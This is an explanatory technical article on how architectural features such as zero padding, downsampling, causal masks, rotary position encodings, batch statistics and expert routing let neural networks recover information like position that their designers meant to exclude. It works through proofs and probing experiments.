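# How architectural artifacts give neural networks information their designers did not intend to provide

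## What a network is told and what its structure adds

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of its computation. It determines which numbers each layer combines, in what order, and which parts share weights. Engineers often choose an architecture to limit what information the network can use. For example, an image classifier should recognize a cat anywhere in the frame, and a language model that predicts the next word must not have access to that word beforehand. But the architecture also has side effects, called architectural artifacts, and some of them let back in the information it was meant to keep out. These artifacts come from how people build or run the network, not from the data or any input supplied on purpose.

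In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same picture patch at either the top left or the bottom right of a black image and trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type of image network, to tell the two positions apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 filter, followed by global max pooling, which keeps only the largest response found anywhere in the image. By the usual account of these operations, both images should produce the same largest response, so the network should do no better than chance. Instead, it classified the location perfectly because of how the convolutional layer handles the edges of the image.

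### The building blocks

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The grid of sums that results is a feature map: high values mark the places where the filter's pattern occurs. In one dimension, a filter $f$ of width $2k+1$ turns an input $x$ into

$$y[t] = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} f[j]\,x[t-j].$$

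A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, which is called weight sharing. This greatly reduces the number of parameters and makes the layer equivariant to translation, meaning that shifting an object in the image shifts the response by the same amount. Invariance is a stronger property, where the shift leaves the output unchanged.

A 5 × 5 filter centered on a corner pixel extends two pixels beyond the edges of the image. If the layer skips positions where the filter doesn't fit, the feature map comes out two pixels smaller on every side. Padding fills the missing positions and keeps the size constant. Zero padding, the common choice, adds a frame of zeros around the image and every later feature map. Circular padding uses pixels from the opposite side instead.

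Networks also shrink their feature maps on purpose. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, so the next layer works on a grid half as wide and half as high. Pooling replaces each small block of values with its average or maximum. A unit's receptive field, the area of the input it draws on, is larger in deeper layers, and in modern networks it typically grows to several times the size of the image. Finally, global pooling reduces each feature map to a single number, whatever the map's size.

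Most language models use a different design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer scores a pair of tokens by the inner product of one token's query with the other's key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one (using the softmax function), and gives each token the weighted average of the values.

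During training, the model processes a whole text at once and predicts every next token in parallel, so the input also contains the answer to each prediction. A causal mask keeps each position from using the tokens after it. Vaswani and colleagues set the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of zero.

Apart from the mask, nothing in attention depends on word order. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) describes a transformer without position information as "entirely invariant to sequence ordering". To supply word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a position encoding to each token's vector before the first layer. The encoding is a vector of sines and cosines that differs at each position.

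### Why designers expected the information to vanish

Convolution moves the response along with the object, and global pooling ignores where in the feature map a response occurs, so together they should give the same output wherever the object appears in the image. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed global average pooling to replace the fully connected layers at the end of earlier networks, lists as an advantage that it "sums out the spatial information". Before testing this expectation, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) wrote in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that a filter may identify what is in its view but not where in the image it lies.

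A footnote in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how firmly people held this view. The paper describes a small fully connected network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learned to use position and ignored shape. According to the footnote, a convolutional network would be prevented "by design" from doing this. This reasoning would be sound if images had no edges, but Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer convolutional network solved nearly the same task that year.

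For text, the corresponding hope rests on relative position encodings, which describe the distance between two tokens and leave out their places in the text. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, wrote the requirement down first and then solved for it. The score between tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ should depend only on the two tokens' content and on $m-n$. Their solution, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

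$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k,$$

and the absolute positions drop out. Tokens at positions 50 and 47 get the same score as tokens with the same queries and keys at positions 100 and 97.

The algebra is right, but it covers only the scores. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which all use forms of RoPE. One source is the causal mask. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by a sum over all the tokens the mask permits, and that sum has more terms for later tokens.

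In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) left out positional encodings altogether, an approach known as NoPE. Their causal models remained competitive with standard ones, and probes could recover position from the activations. The researchers conjecture that the causal mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede each one. However, the mask may not fully replace positional encodings. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports a test with artificial position biases in the training data, in which a model with a causal mask and no encodings learned a bias toward the beginning of the sequence but not toward other positions.

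### What counts as an unintended channel

Every network has a specification, written or implicit, of what each output may depend on. An unintended channel is a route through the structure of the computation by which information outside that specification reaches the output. Researchers can test for one by making a change that should not affect the output, such as moving a patch or swapping the other examples in the batch, and checking whether the output changes.

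For language models Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, state the requirement exactly, under the name prefix invariance. If two token sequences $x$ and $x'$ agree up to and including position $t$, then the activations $h_\ell$ at position $t$ must agree in every layer $\ell$:

$$x_{\le t} = x'_{\le t} \;\Rightarrow\; h_\ell(x)_t = h_\ell(x')_t.$$

The rule that later tokens must not influence earlier ones applies to the whole computation, so checking any single part cannot show that it holds. Kim and colleagues planted 192 faults in eight public models, each of which broke this rule. Inspecting the attention masks caught none of them, because the masks were still correct. In the team's own software, two alignment steps that were each correct in isolation had together exposed one future token.

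The definition depends on the specification, so the same information can be legitimate in one network and a leak in another. Vaswani and colleagues' transformer takes absolute position as an input, whereas RoPE's inner product is designed to exclude it. Unintended information can also be helpful, as when Haviv and colleagues' models benefit from the position information they recover.

Borders and masks are the best-studied sources, but there are others, including downsampling. A layer with stride 2 keeps every second position, so moving the input by one pixel changes which values are kept. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) points out that pooling with a stride above 1 breaks equivariance, but that a global average taken directly afterwards can restore invariance. Downsampling therefore reveals position only in some arrangements.

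The causal mask lets the first token in a text attend only to itself. In many models this is always the same special token, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, so its activations are identical in every text. Later tokens can use it as a fixed reference point. It is usually also an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention from all the others.

Batch normalization rescales activations by the mean and variance of the examples that the hardware processes together, so each example's activations depend slightly on the others. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) trained image networks to pick out a picture's match from among many other pictures. With ordinary batch normalization, the model reached a low training loss without learning good representations, and the paper suggests that information leaking through the batch may have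 been the reason.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, but only a few process any given token. In expert-choice routing, each expert picks its top-scoring tokens from a pool, so whether it picks an early token can depend on later ones. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) considered a model with nine such layers, 16 experts and an average of two experts per token. They calculated that the assignments could in theory carry about 50 bits per token, compared with the roughly 15 bits needed to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000, the size they used.

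| Artifact | Information it carries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image borders | Where in the image something lies | Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer network separates top left from bottom right |
| Downsampling | Where an object lies relative to the coarser grid | A one-pixel shift changes which values a stride-2 layer keeps |
| Causal mask | Roughly how many tokens come before | Haviv and colleagues' models work without position encodings |
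| Sequence start | Which token stands first; a landmark for later ones | Ruscio and colleagues found identical BOS activations across eight prompts |
| Batch statistics | Something about the other examples in the batch | Low loss without good features in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* |
| Expert routing | Something about later tokens | Up to about 50 bits per token in Wang and colleagues' calculation |

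### Shortcuts in the data are a different matter

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. One of their examples is a network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that learned to recognize particular hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each. Researchers also plant such cues on purpose. For example, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) added watermarks to a set of small photographs. In both cases the cue is in the pictures, so better pictures would remove it.

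An architectural artifact persists when the data changes. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) shows this with a causal transformer whose weights were random and frozen. When the transformer was fed random vectors, position could still be read from its activations, more accurately with more layers. The input contained no text, so this information could not have come from patterns in word order.

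Biases in the data and the architecture often work together. Photographers tend to center the subject, with the sky at the top and sofas near the bottom. A network can use this bias in the data only if it can detect position, which zero padding allows it to do. Varying the images or changing how the network handles their borders can therefore reduce this effect. Kayhan and van Gemert add that a network should use location when it distinguishes the classes.

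### Available, decodable, used

"The network has position information" can mean at least three things, which need different evidence. The information is available if it can be calculated from what the network receives, and researchers can prove this without examining a trained model. It is decodable if a second model can predict it from the network's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model they train to predict the property while the network's weights stay fixed. The information is used if the network's output depends on it. To show this, researchers have to intervene by changing only that information and observing the output.

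Whether a property can be decoded from a network's activations depends on the strength of the probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures all the information the activations share with the property, so successful decoding then shows little more than that the information is available. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, often linear ones, and use controls. When Islam and colleagues trained a small probe to read position from frozen image networks, they also trained the same probe directly on the images, and it recovered almost no position information.

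Researchers most often skip the step of showing that a network uses the information that can be decoded from its activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely took this use for granted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read from a network and what affected its answers. They trained a vision transformer, which treats squares of an image as tokens, to count objects. Then they transplanted activations between images (activation patching). In the last layers, linear probes read the count from the object tokens with more than 90 percent accuracy, yet transplanting those tokens had no effect. In the middle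 layers, the probes did poorly, but moving a single object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from one to two. The middle layers may have held the count in a form that a linear probe misses. This limitation does not affect the last-layer result, because the probes succeeded there.

Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by weight in the probe and by influence on the model's True/False answer. Two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting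 features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. On held-out statements the difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller, 12.2 against 8.5 percent, so the probe-only features had some effect on the model's behavior but were poor guides to it.

In the patch example, we can be sure the network uses the location because the location is its answer. Most evidence about larger models is less direct. Ruscio and colleagues traced absolute position into attention scores and identified where much of it comes from, but they did not connect its size to any fully characterized effect on the models' outputs.

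## What can be proved about borders, pooling and attention masks

To prove that information is available, it is enough to write down what a layer computes and find two inputs that should give the same output but don't. A proof can also show that information is unavailable, by ruling out every possible choice of weights. Most of these proofs need only a row of eight pixels or a few tokens, so a reader can check them by hand.

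### How often a filter touches each pixel

Kayhan and van Gemert compared ways of handling borders by counting. For a pixel at position $a$, they count the filter placements that cover it:

$$C(a) = \sum_i \sum_{j=-k}^{k} [\,i = a - j\,].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and $i$ runs over the positions on which the layer centers its filter. In the middle of an image, the count is $2k+1$, the width of the filter. Near the border, the count depends on which positions the layer includes.

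With a row of eight pixels and a filter three pixels wide, valid convolution centers the filter only at positions 2 to 7, where it fits entirely within the row, so only one placement covers pixel 1. Same convolution centers the filter on every pixel and needs one padded value at each end. Full convolution adds the placements where the filter overlaps the row by just one pixel, which makes the output wider than the input.

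| Border handling | Filter centers | Count for pixels 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| Same, padded with zeros | 1 to 8 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Full, padded with zeros | 0 to 9 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Same, circular padding | 1 to 8 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that valid convolution is the most prone to exploiting location, same convolution with zero padding is also prone to it, and the other two are not. In a single layer, the location information comes from the missing filter placements rather than from the zeros, since valid convolution adds no zeros.

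With same convolution, the output of global max pooling can depend on where a bright pixel is. Suppose a row has pixels numbered 1 to 8, and a filter with a single weight of 1 computes $y[t] = x[t+1]$, which moves the row one pixel to the left. If the only bright pixel, with value 1, is at the left end, its response belongs at position 0. Same convolution doesn't compute that position, so the feature map is all zeros and pooling gives 0. If the bright pixel is at the right end, its response is at position 7 and pooling gives 1. Full convolution and circular padding give 1 in both cases, because full convolution keeps position 0 and circular padding moves that response to position 8.

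This filter cuts off only a slice of a wider object, but a slightly different one still works. The filter $y[t] = x[t+1] - x[t]$ responds to the left edge of a bright block. If the block covers pixels 1 to 3, that response falls at position 0, outside the image, and the maximum is 0. If the block covers pixels 6 to 8, the response falls at position 5 and the maximum is 1. A single 5 × 5 filter could use a two-dimensional version of this method to separate the top-left patch from the bottom-right one.

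With more layers, the border affects pixels further from the edge. Four layers of the one-pixel shift push the bright pixel out of the row if it starts at positions 1 to 4 and keep it if it starts at positions 5 to 8, so the pooled value shows which half of the row it started in. In general, $L$ layers with filters of width $2k+1$ can push out a response that starts up to $kL$ pixels from the edge. After a layer with stride 2, each further step covers two of the original pixels, so in deep networks the effect quickly reaches the middle of the image.

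### Why equal counts do not remove location

Counting covers only one layer at a time and only the pixels of the image. But a convolutional layer usually adds the same constant, called a bias, at every position, so even a completely black image can produce a feature map of nonzero values. The next layer pads that map with zeros, and the drop from the constant to zero marks the border.

*Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding* (Hwang and Kang, 2022) builds position markers in this way. A first layer with weights of zero and a bias of 1 outputs 1 at all eight positions, whatever the image contains. A second layer, using same convolution with three weights of 1, turns this into 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, which makes the counts from before available to the network as numbers. Adding a bias of −3 leaves −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, and with other weights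 the layer can mark just one end. Each further layer can move the marker inward by one position. With $n$ layers, a network can single out any of the first or last $n-1$ positions to arbitrary accuracy, so five layers cover a row of eight.

Their proof concerns same convolution, where the counts were unequal anyway. Full convolution is the harder test, since it touches every pixel equally often, but the bias exposes the border there too. Let the first layer produce two feature maps on positions 0 to 9:

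$$A[t] = x[t+1], \qquad B[t] = 1.$$

The second layer then combines them and sets negative results to zero:

$$h[t] = \max(0,\; A[t] - B[t-1]).$$

If the bright pixel is at position 1, then $A[0] = 1$. $B[-1]$ lies outside the map, so it is a padded zero, and $h[0] = 1$. If the bright pixel is anywhere else, a 1 in $B$ cancels the 1 in $A$. Global max pooling therefore gives 1 when the bright pixel is leftmost and 0 when it is at any of the other seven positions. Two layers with three-wide filters are enough to distinguish the leftmost position, although every pixel has a count of 3 in the first layer.

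Full convolution uses every pixel equally often, but this removes location information only under further conditions. The layers must not downsample, and they must have no biases or anything else that turns zeros into nonzero values, such as the offset that batch normalization learns. The area around the object must also be exactly zero, because the first layer can detect the edge of the image against a gray background. Under these conditions, the network behaves as if the image were surrounded by endless zeros, and moving the object only moves the responses.

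Valid convolution, by contrast, can lose responses at the edges but can't mark where the edges are, because a constant map stays constant when the filter never extends past its border. Each output is the same function of the pixels in its receptive field, and location only determines whether that field fits inside the image.

With circular padding, every convolutional layer is exactly equivariant to shifts, whatever the network's depth or biases, so global pooling at the end makes the whole network exactly invariant. *On the Universal Approximation Property of Deep Fully Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lin, Shen and Li, 2022) also proves that such networks can approximate every shift-invariant function to any accuracy, given enough layers, at least two channels (parallel feature maps) per layer and filters at least two pixels wide. With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its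 output, one channel is enough. Circular padding therefore excludes only the functions that depend on location. These results apply to circular shifts, in which an object that leaves on the right comes back on the left, unlike objects in ordinary photographs.

### A universality theorem for zero padding

Zero padding removes the restriction to shift-equivariant functions entirely. Hwang and Kang consider fully convolutional networks, which consist only of convolutional layers and activation functions and give an output as wide as the input. Let $F$ be any continuous function that maps inputs with $c$ channels and $d$ positions to outputs with $c'$ channels and $d$ positions, on a closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a zero-padded network $f$ with three-wide filters such that

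$$\sup_{x \in K} \lVert f(x) - F(x) \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

The activation function can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. The theorem also gives the smallest sufficient depth: two layers for $d = 1$ or 2, three layers for $d = 3$, and $d-1$ layers for $d \ge 4$. A row of eight pixels needs seven layers because information moves only one position per layer and the first output may have to depend on the last pixel. For $d = 3$, two layers would carry information far enough, but the shared weights would still tie the outputs at neighboring positions too closely together. A companion theorem shows that $c + c' + 2$ channels are enough if the network can be as deep as necessary, under a mild condition on the activation function.

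In the proof, the border markers let the network compute different functions at different positions, even though its weights are the same everywhere. Suppose the network should output the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at position 2 and zero everywhere else. It can multiply three shifted copies of the input, but the shared weights also produce $x_2x_3x_4$ at position 3, and so on along the row. Multiplying by a marker that is 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere removes the unwanted products. Sums of such terms give any polynomial at any position, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded set (the Stone–Weierstrass theorem).

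The theorem covers a function that ignores the image and outputs 1, 2, 3, …, $d$, so a zero-padded convolutional network can give every pixel its own coordinate, even when the image is blank. A network with circular padding cannot do this with any weights, because a blank image produces the same value at every position in every layer.

We can infer little from the theorem about the networks people train. It fixes the size of the image and puts no useful limit on the number of channels or the size of the weights. For a row of 224 pixels, a common image width, it would require 223 layers. Practical networks are far shallower because they downsample.

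### Downsampling and the odd step

Downsampling gives a network information about location even without a border. The table shows what happens when a small pattern in a row, the values 3 and 1, moves right by one pixel and then by another. It compares the results of keeping only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 with those of pooling neighboring pairs by their maximum or their average.

| Input | Every second value | Maximum of each pair | Average of each pair |
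|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 0 | 0 3 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 3 1 0 | 0 1.5 0.5 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 | 0 0 3 0 | 0 0 3 0 | 0 0 2 0 |

Moving the pattern by two pixels shifts each output by one place, as equivariance on the coarser grid requires, but moving it by one pixel changes the output values. If the network keeps every second value, global max pooling gives 3, 1 and 3 for moves of zero, one and two pixels, so the result depends on whether the pattern moved by an odd or even number of pixels.

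Whether the final output is the same for all three rows depends on how the network combines local and global pooling. A global maximum after max pooling gives 3 for every row, and a global average after average pooling gives 0.5 for every row. Swapping the combinations breaks this invariance. For example, averaging the max-pooled rows gives 0.75, 1 and 0.75. The invariance can also be lost when another convolution and activation function come between the local and global pooling.

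This effect reveals less than a border does, because it gives an object's position relative to the coarser grid but not which part of the image the object is in. A network that halves its feature maps five times can distinguish up to 32 offsets in each direction, after which the pattern repeats. Circular padding doesn't prevent the effect. The three rows above would give the same results on a ring, and Lin and colleagues' guarantee covers only networks that don't downsample.

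### Counting with a causal mask

An attention layer without position encodings or a mask gives token $i$ the output

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. Both sums include every token, and the order of addition doesn't matter. If two tokens trade places, their outputs trade places and nothing else changes. The feed-forward layers between the attention layers process each token separately, so this holds for the whole network. The word "bites" gets the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", whatever the weights. As Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, note, such a model treats a text as a bag of words.

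A causal mask ends both sums at $j = i$. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that this lets a model count the tokens before each position, and Kazemnejad and colleagues give explicit weights that do it with one attention head. In their construction, the first coordinate of every token's vector is 1, the second is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for all others, and the third is empty. The keys copy only the first coordinate, so they are all equal and each token spreads its attention evenly. The values copy only the second coordinate. If the BOS token has position 0, token $i$ averages $i+1$ values, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0:

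$$o_i = \frac{1 + 0 + \dots + 0}{i+1} = \frac{1}{i+1}.$$

The head writes this number into the third coordinate. It is different at every position, but the differences soon become tiny.

| Position $i$ | Output $1/(i+1)$ | Difference from the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.0196 | 0.00038 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000097 |

The step at position 100 is about 1,700 times smaller than the step at position 1. This doesn't matter in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighboring positions begin to round to the same value somewhere past position 180.

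Next, a feed-forward layer must turn $1/(i+1)$ back into an ordinary position number. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that it can, because a wide enough layer can approximate any continuous function. But the function gets steeper at later positions, since the position must rise by 1 while the input falls by only $1/((i+1)(i+2))$. At position 100 the slope is about −10,300. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that the layer needs more hidden units as the maximum length grows. Even without this conversion, telling neighboring positions apart requires rapidly growing weights.

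Once the position is in the residual stream, later layers can also compute distances between tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the token at position $t$ a query that begins with $(1, -t)$ and the token at position $i$ a key that begins with $(i, 1)$. The first two coordinates contribute $i - t$ to the attention score, so attention decreases with distance. A causal mask and a BOS token are therefore enough, in principle, to produce both absolute and relative position encodings.

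This construction needs the BOS token. If a text consists of one token repeated, with no special token at the start, every position averages identical vectors, and the result is the same however many there are. All positions therefore have the same activations in every layer, and no choice of weights can make position available. The mask makes later positions average more vectors, but the number of vectors affects the average only if the tokens differ.

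This limit applies to ordinary attention, whose weights sum to one. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) describes a layer that also feeds a weighted average of its own earlier outputs back into each new output. Even without position encoding in this feedback, a constant input can produce a signal that depends on position. If the input contributes 1 at every step and the layer adds half the plain average of its earlier outputs, the outputs are 1, 1.5, 1.625, 1.6875 and so on.

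Without the mask, each token in Kazemnejad and colleagues' attention head averages the values of all $T$ tokens in the text, and the result is always $1/T$. Every token gets 0.1 in a text of ten tokens and 0.01 in a text of a hundred. The model can therefore determine the length of the text from this value, but not the position of any token.

### Absolute position under a relative encoding

To isolate the effect of position under RoPE, suppose the content is the same everywhere, so that the score is some function $f(i-j)$ of the distance alone. With a causal mask, the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ is

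$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}.$$

The numerator depends only on distance. The denominator gains a positive term at each position, so $Z_{i+1}$ is always larger than $Z_i$. A token at a given distance therefore gets less attention later in the text. If all scores are equal, the token three places back gets a weight of 1/51 from position 50 and 1/101 from position 100.

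How quickly this effect fades depends on $f$. Ruscio and colleagues note that if the infinite sum of $e^{f(d)}$ converges, $Z_i$ approaches a limit and the dependence on position weakens. This happens with ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. If each step back halves the term, then $Z_i = 2 - 2^{-i}$, which is 1 at the first token, 1.75 at position 2 and within a tenth of a percent of its limit by position 10. RoPE's scores don't fall off this way. For a fixed query and key, they are sums of cosines and stay above some floor, so $Z_i$ keeps growing roughly in proportion to $i$. But each new term is a smaller share of the total, so neighboring positions become harder to distinguish, as with $1/(i+1)$.

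*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that any nondegenerate RoPE head has uneven attention weights at some position, even when all the tokens are identical. This unevenness alone doesn't affect the head's output, since any weighted average of identical values is the same. It can affect the output when the sequence starts with a BOS token. The distance from token $i$ to the BOS token is $i - 0 = i$, which is also token $i$'s absolute position, so a head that compares attention to the BOS token with attention to the rest can obtain absolute position from a purely relative encoding.

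An experiment that removes the mask doesn't necessarily remove all the position information that the denominator carries. Ruscio and colleagues argue that the denominator stops contributing without the mask, because every token then sums over the same number of terms. But the sum can still vary with position even though the number of terms is constant. Take five tokens without a mask, and let each step away from a token, in either direction, halve the term. The middle token has a denominator of $1 + 2(0.5) + 2(0.25) = 2.5$, while a token at either end has $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 \approx 1.94$, because it has neighbors on only one side. This is the same border effect as in image networks, but in a model with no padding.

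### Variance as a clock

The constructions so far use carefully chosen weights. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* explains why position can be read even from a causal transformer with random weights and random inputs. The initial weights are small, so the attention scores are all close to zero and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can attend to. With positions counted from 1, the output at position $m$ is then roughly an average of $m$ independent random vectors. The variance of such an average falls in proportion to $1/m$, just as a poll's margin of error shrinks with more respondents. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions and the initial weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, each coordinate of the output has variance

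$$\operatorname{Var}(o_m) = \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}.$$

For the paper's values, $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, this is 0.094 at the first token and 0.00094 at the hundredth.

Transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard variance before the next attention layer (layer normalization), which might seem to erase the signal. It doesn't, because the attention output first joins the token's own vector in the residual stream. That vector has variance $\sigma^2$ at every position. The token's own share of the total variance is therefore

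$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4/m} = \frac{m}{m + d^2\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.4 percent at the first token, 17 percent at the 50th and 30 percent at the 100th. Rescaling the whole vector leaves these proportions unchanged.

This signal doesn't require a BOS token, but it does require a text with different tokens. If a text repeated one token, averaging wouldn't reduce the variance at all. Real text lies somewhere between that case and the independent random vectors of the derivation. The variance also falls more slowly at later positions. It halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 1 percent between positions 100 and 101. Without the mask, every token averages over the whole text of length $L$, so the variance is $d^2\sigma^4/L$ everywhere and again provides information about the length but not the position.

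### What training does with these possibilities

A proof that suitable weights exist shows that the information is available to the network. It doesn't show that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, will find those weights, or that a trained network's output depends on the information. The negative results are stronger because they cover all possible weights, including any that training could produce. Attention without a mask or position encodings can't recover word order, and a network with circular padding and no downsampling can't recover location, however long it is trained.

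Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a model without position encodings could represent absolute positions, but when they compared trained models, they found its attention patterns closest to those of a relative encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* disputes that the causal mask works as a position encoding at all. If it did, the paper argues, the trained model should have been able to learn a preference for any part of a text, not only for the beginning. The paper's alternative explanation is that repeated causal attention favors early tokens because their content passes into later tokens at every layer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, but it is evidence against treating the construction in the proof as a description of trained models.

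The size of the required weights may explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues analyze an idealized form of training that favors small weights, to determine which tasks a model will still solve on texts longer than those it trained on. One task is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This requires each token to attend to the one directly before it, which takes large weights at late positions when the position information comes from $1/(i+1)$. Their theory doesn't predict that models without position encodings will carry this skill over to longer texts as well as models with learned encodings. In their experiments, the models without encodings did poorly on the task, even after an extensive search over training settings.

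## Reading position out of image networks

In 2017, a group training a network to predict where drivers look noticed that padding might give the network information about position. Drivers mostly look straight ahead, so such a network can do well by always marking the middle of the frame. To test whether convolutional networks could locate the middle, the group trained several of them to output a white square at the center of a black map when given blank or noisy images. The input was unrelated to the target, so a network could succeed only if it had position information from somewhere else.

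The networks had the same number of parameters but different receptive fields. The images were 128 pixels wide, the output map 32 cells and the square 4 cells. A cell just outside the square is 14 cells, or 56 pixels, from the nearest edge, so its receptive field must be at least 112 pixels wide to reach the padding. Networks with smaller receptive fields produced a square that was too large, because every cell whose receptive field didn't reach the padding gave the same output as the center. As the receptive field grew, the square shrank to the right size and the error fell to zero.

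Cropping the images and target maps at random during training kept every network from learning the map. The network adds its padding after the crop, so the border no longer had a fixed relation to the square. The driver model also benefited from random crops. A version trained only on central crops had 28 percent higher error on unshifted video and more than 200 percent higher error on video shifted sideways by 800 pixels.

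The experiment with the square shows that networks can learn to get position from padding when nothing else reduces their training error. It doesn't show whether a network trained for another purpose, such as recognizing objects, contains position information too.

### A probe for frozen networks

In 2020, Islam and colleagues tested whether two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152, encode position. They froze the weights and trained a probe to turn the networks' feature maps into a ramp, a picture whose brightness rises evenly from the left edge to the right. The target ramp was the same for every photograph. The probe took feature maps from five depths, resized them to 28 × 28, and applied a single convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and no padding. Without padding, the layer can't detect a border by itself, so it can produce a ramp only if the feature maps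 already differ from left to right.

They trained the probe on about 10,500 photographs and tested it on a different collection. Their main score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the output ranks all pixels correctly from dark to bright and about 0 if the ranking is unrelated to the target.

| Input to the probe | Photographs | Black image | White image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
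| The image itself | 0.012 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.001 |
| VGG16 features | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.591 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.973 |

The blank images are the strongest evidence. They have no sky, ground or centered subject to reveal where a pixel lies, yet the ResNet features gave an almost perfect ramp. Photographs gave slightly worse results, and ResNet's largest errors were on faces, people, cats and airplanes. Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that the same features encode both what an object is and where it is.

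The probe did about as well with a vertical ramp and with a bright spot in the center. With horizontal stripes, it scored only 0.405 for VGG16 and 0.534 for ResNet-152. Stripes are hard for a single linear layer because it has to turn a steady change across the image into one that repeatedly rises and falls. For VGG16, enlarging the probe's filters from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 raised its score on the ramp from 0.542 to 0.828. The 7 × 7 probe scored only 0.060 when given the images themselves, so its extra capacity doesn't explain the result.

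The score also rose with depth. Probes on single stages of VGG16, from the first to the fifth, scored 0.101, 0.344, 0.472, 0.610 and 0.657. Part of this increase may come from the number of feature maps, which grows from 64 to 512. But the last two stages both have 512, and the fifth still scored higher than the fourth.

We would expect a rise if the information starts at the border. VGG16's first stage has two convolutional layers, so padding affects only the outer two pixels on each side of a map 224 pixels wide. The effect spreads inward through the later layers and downsampling, reaching 12 of the 14 columns by the last convolution.

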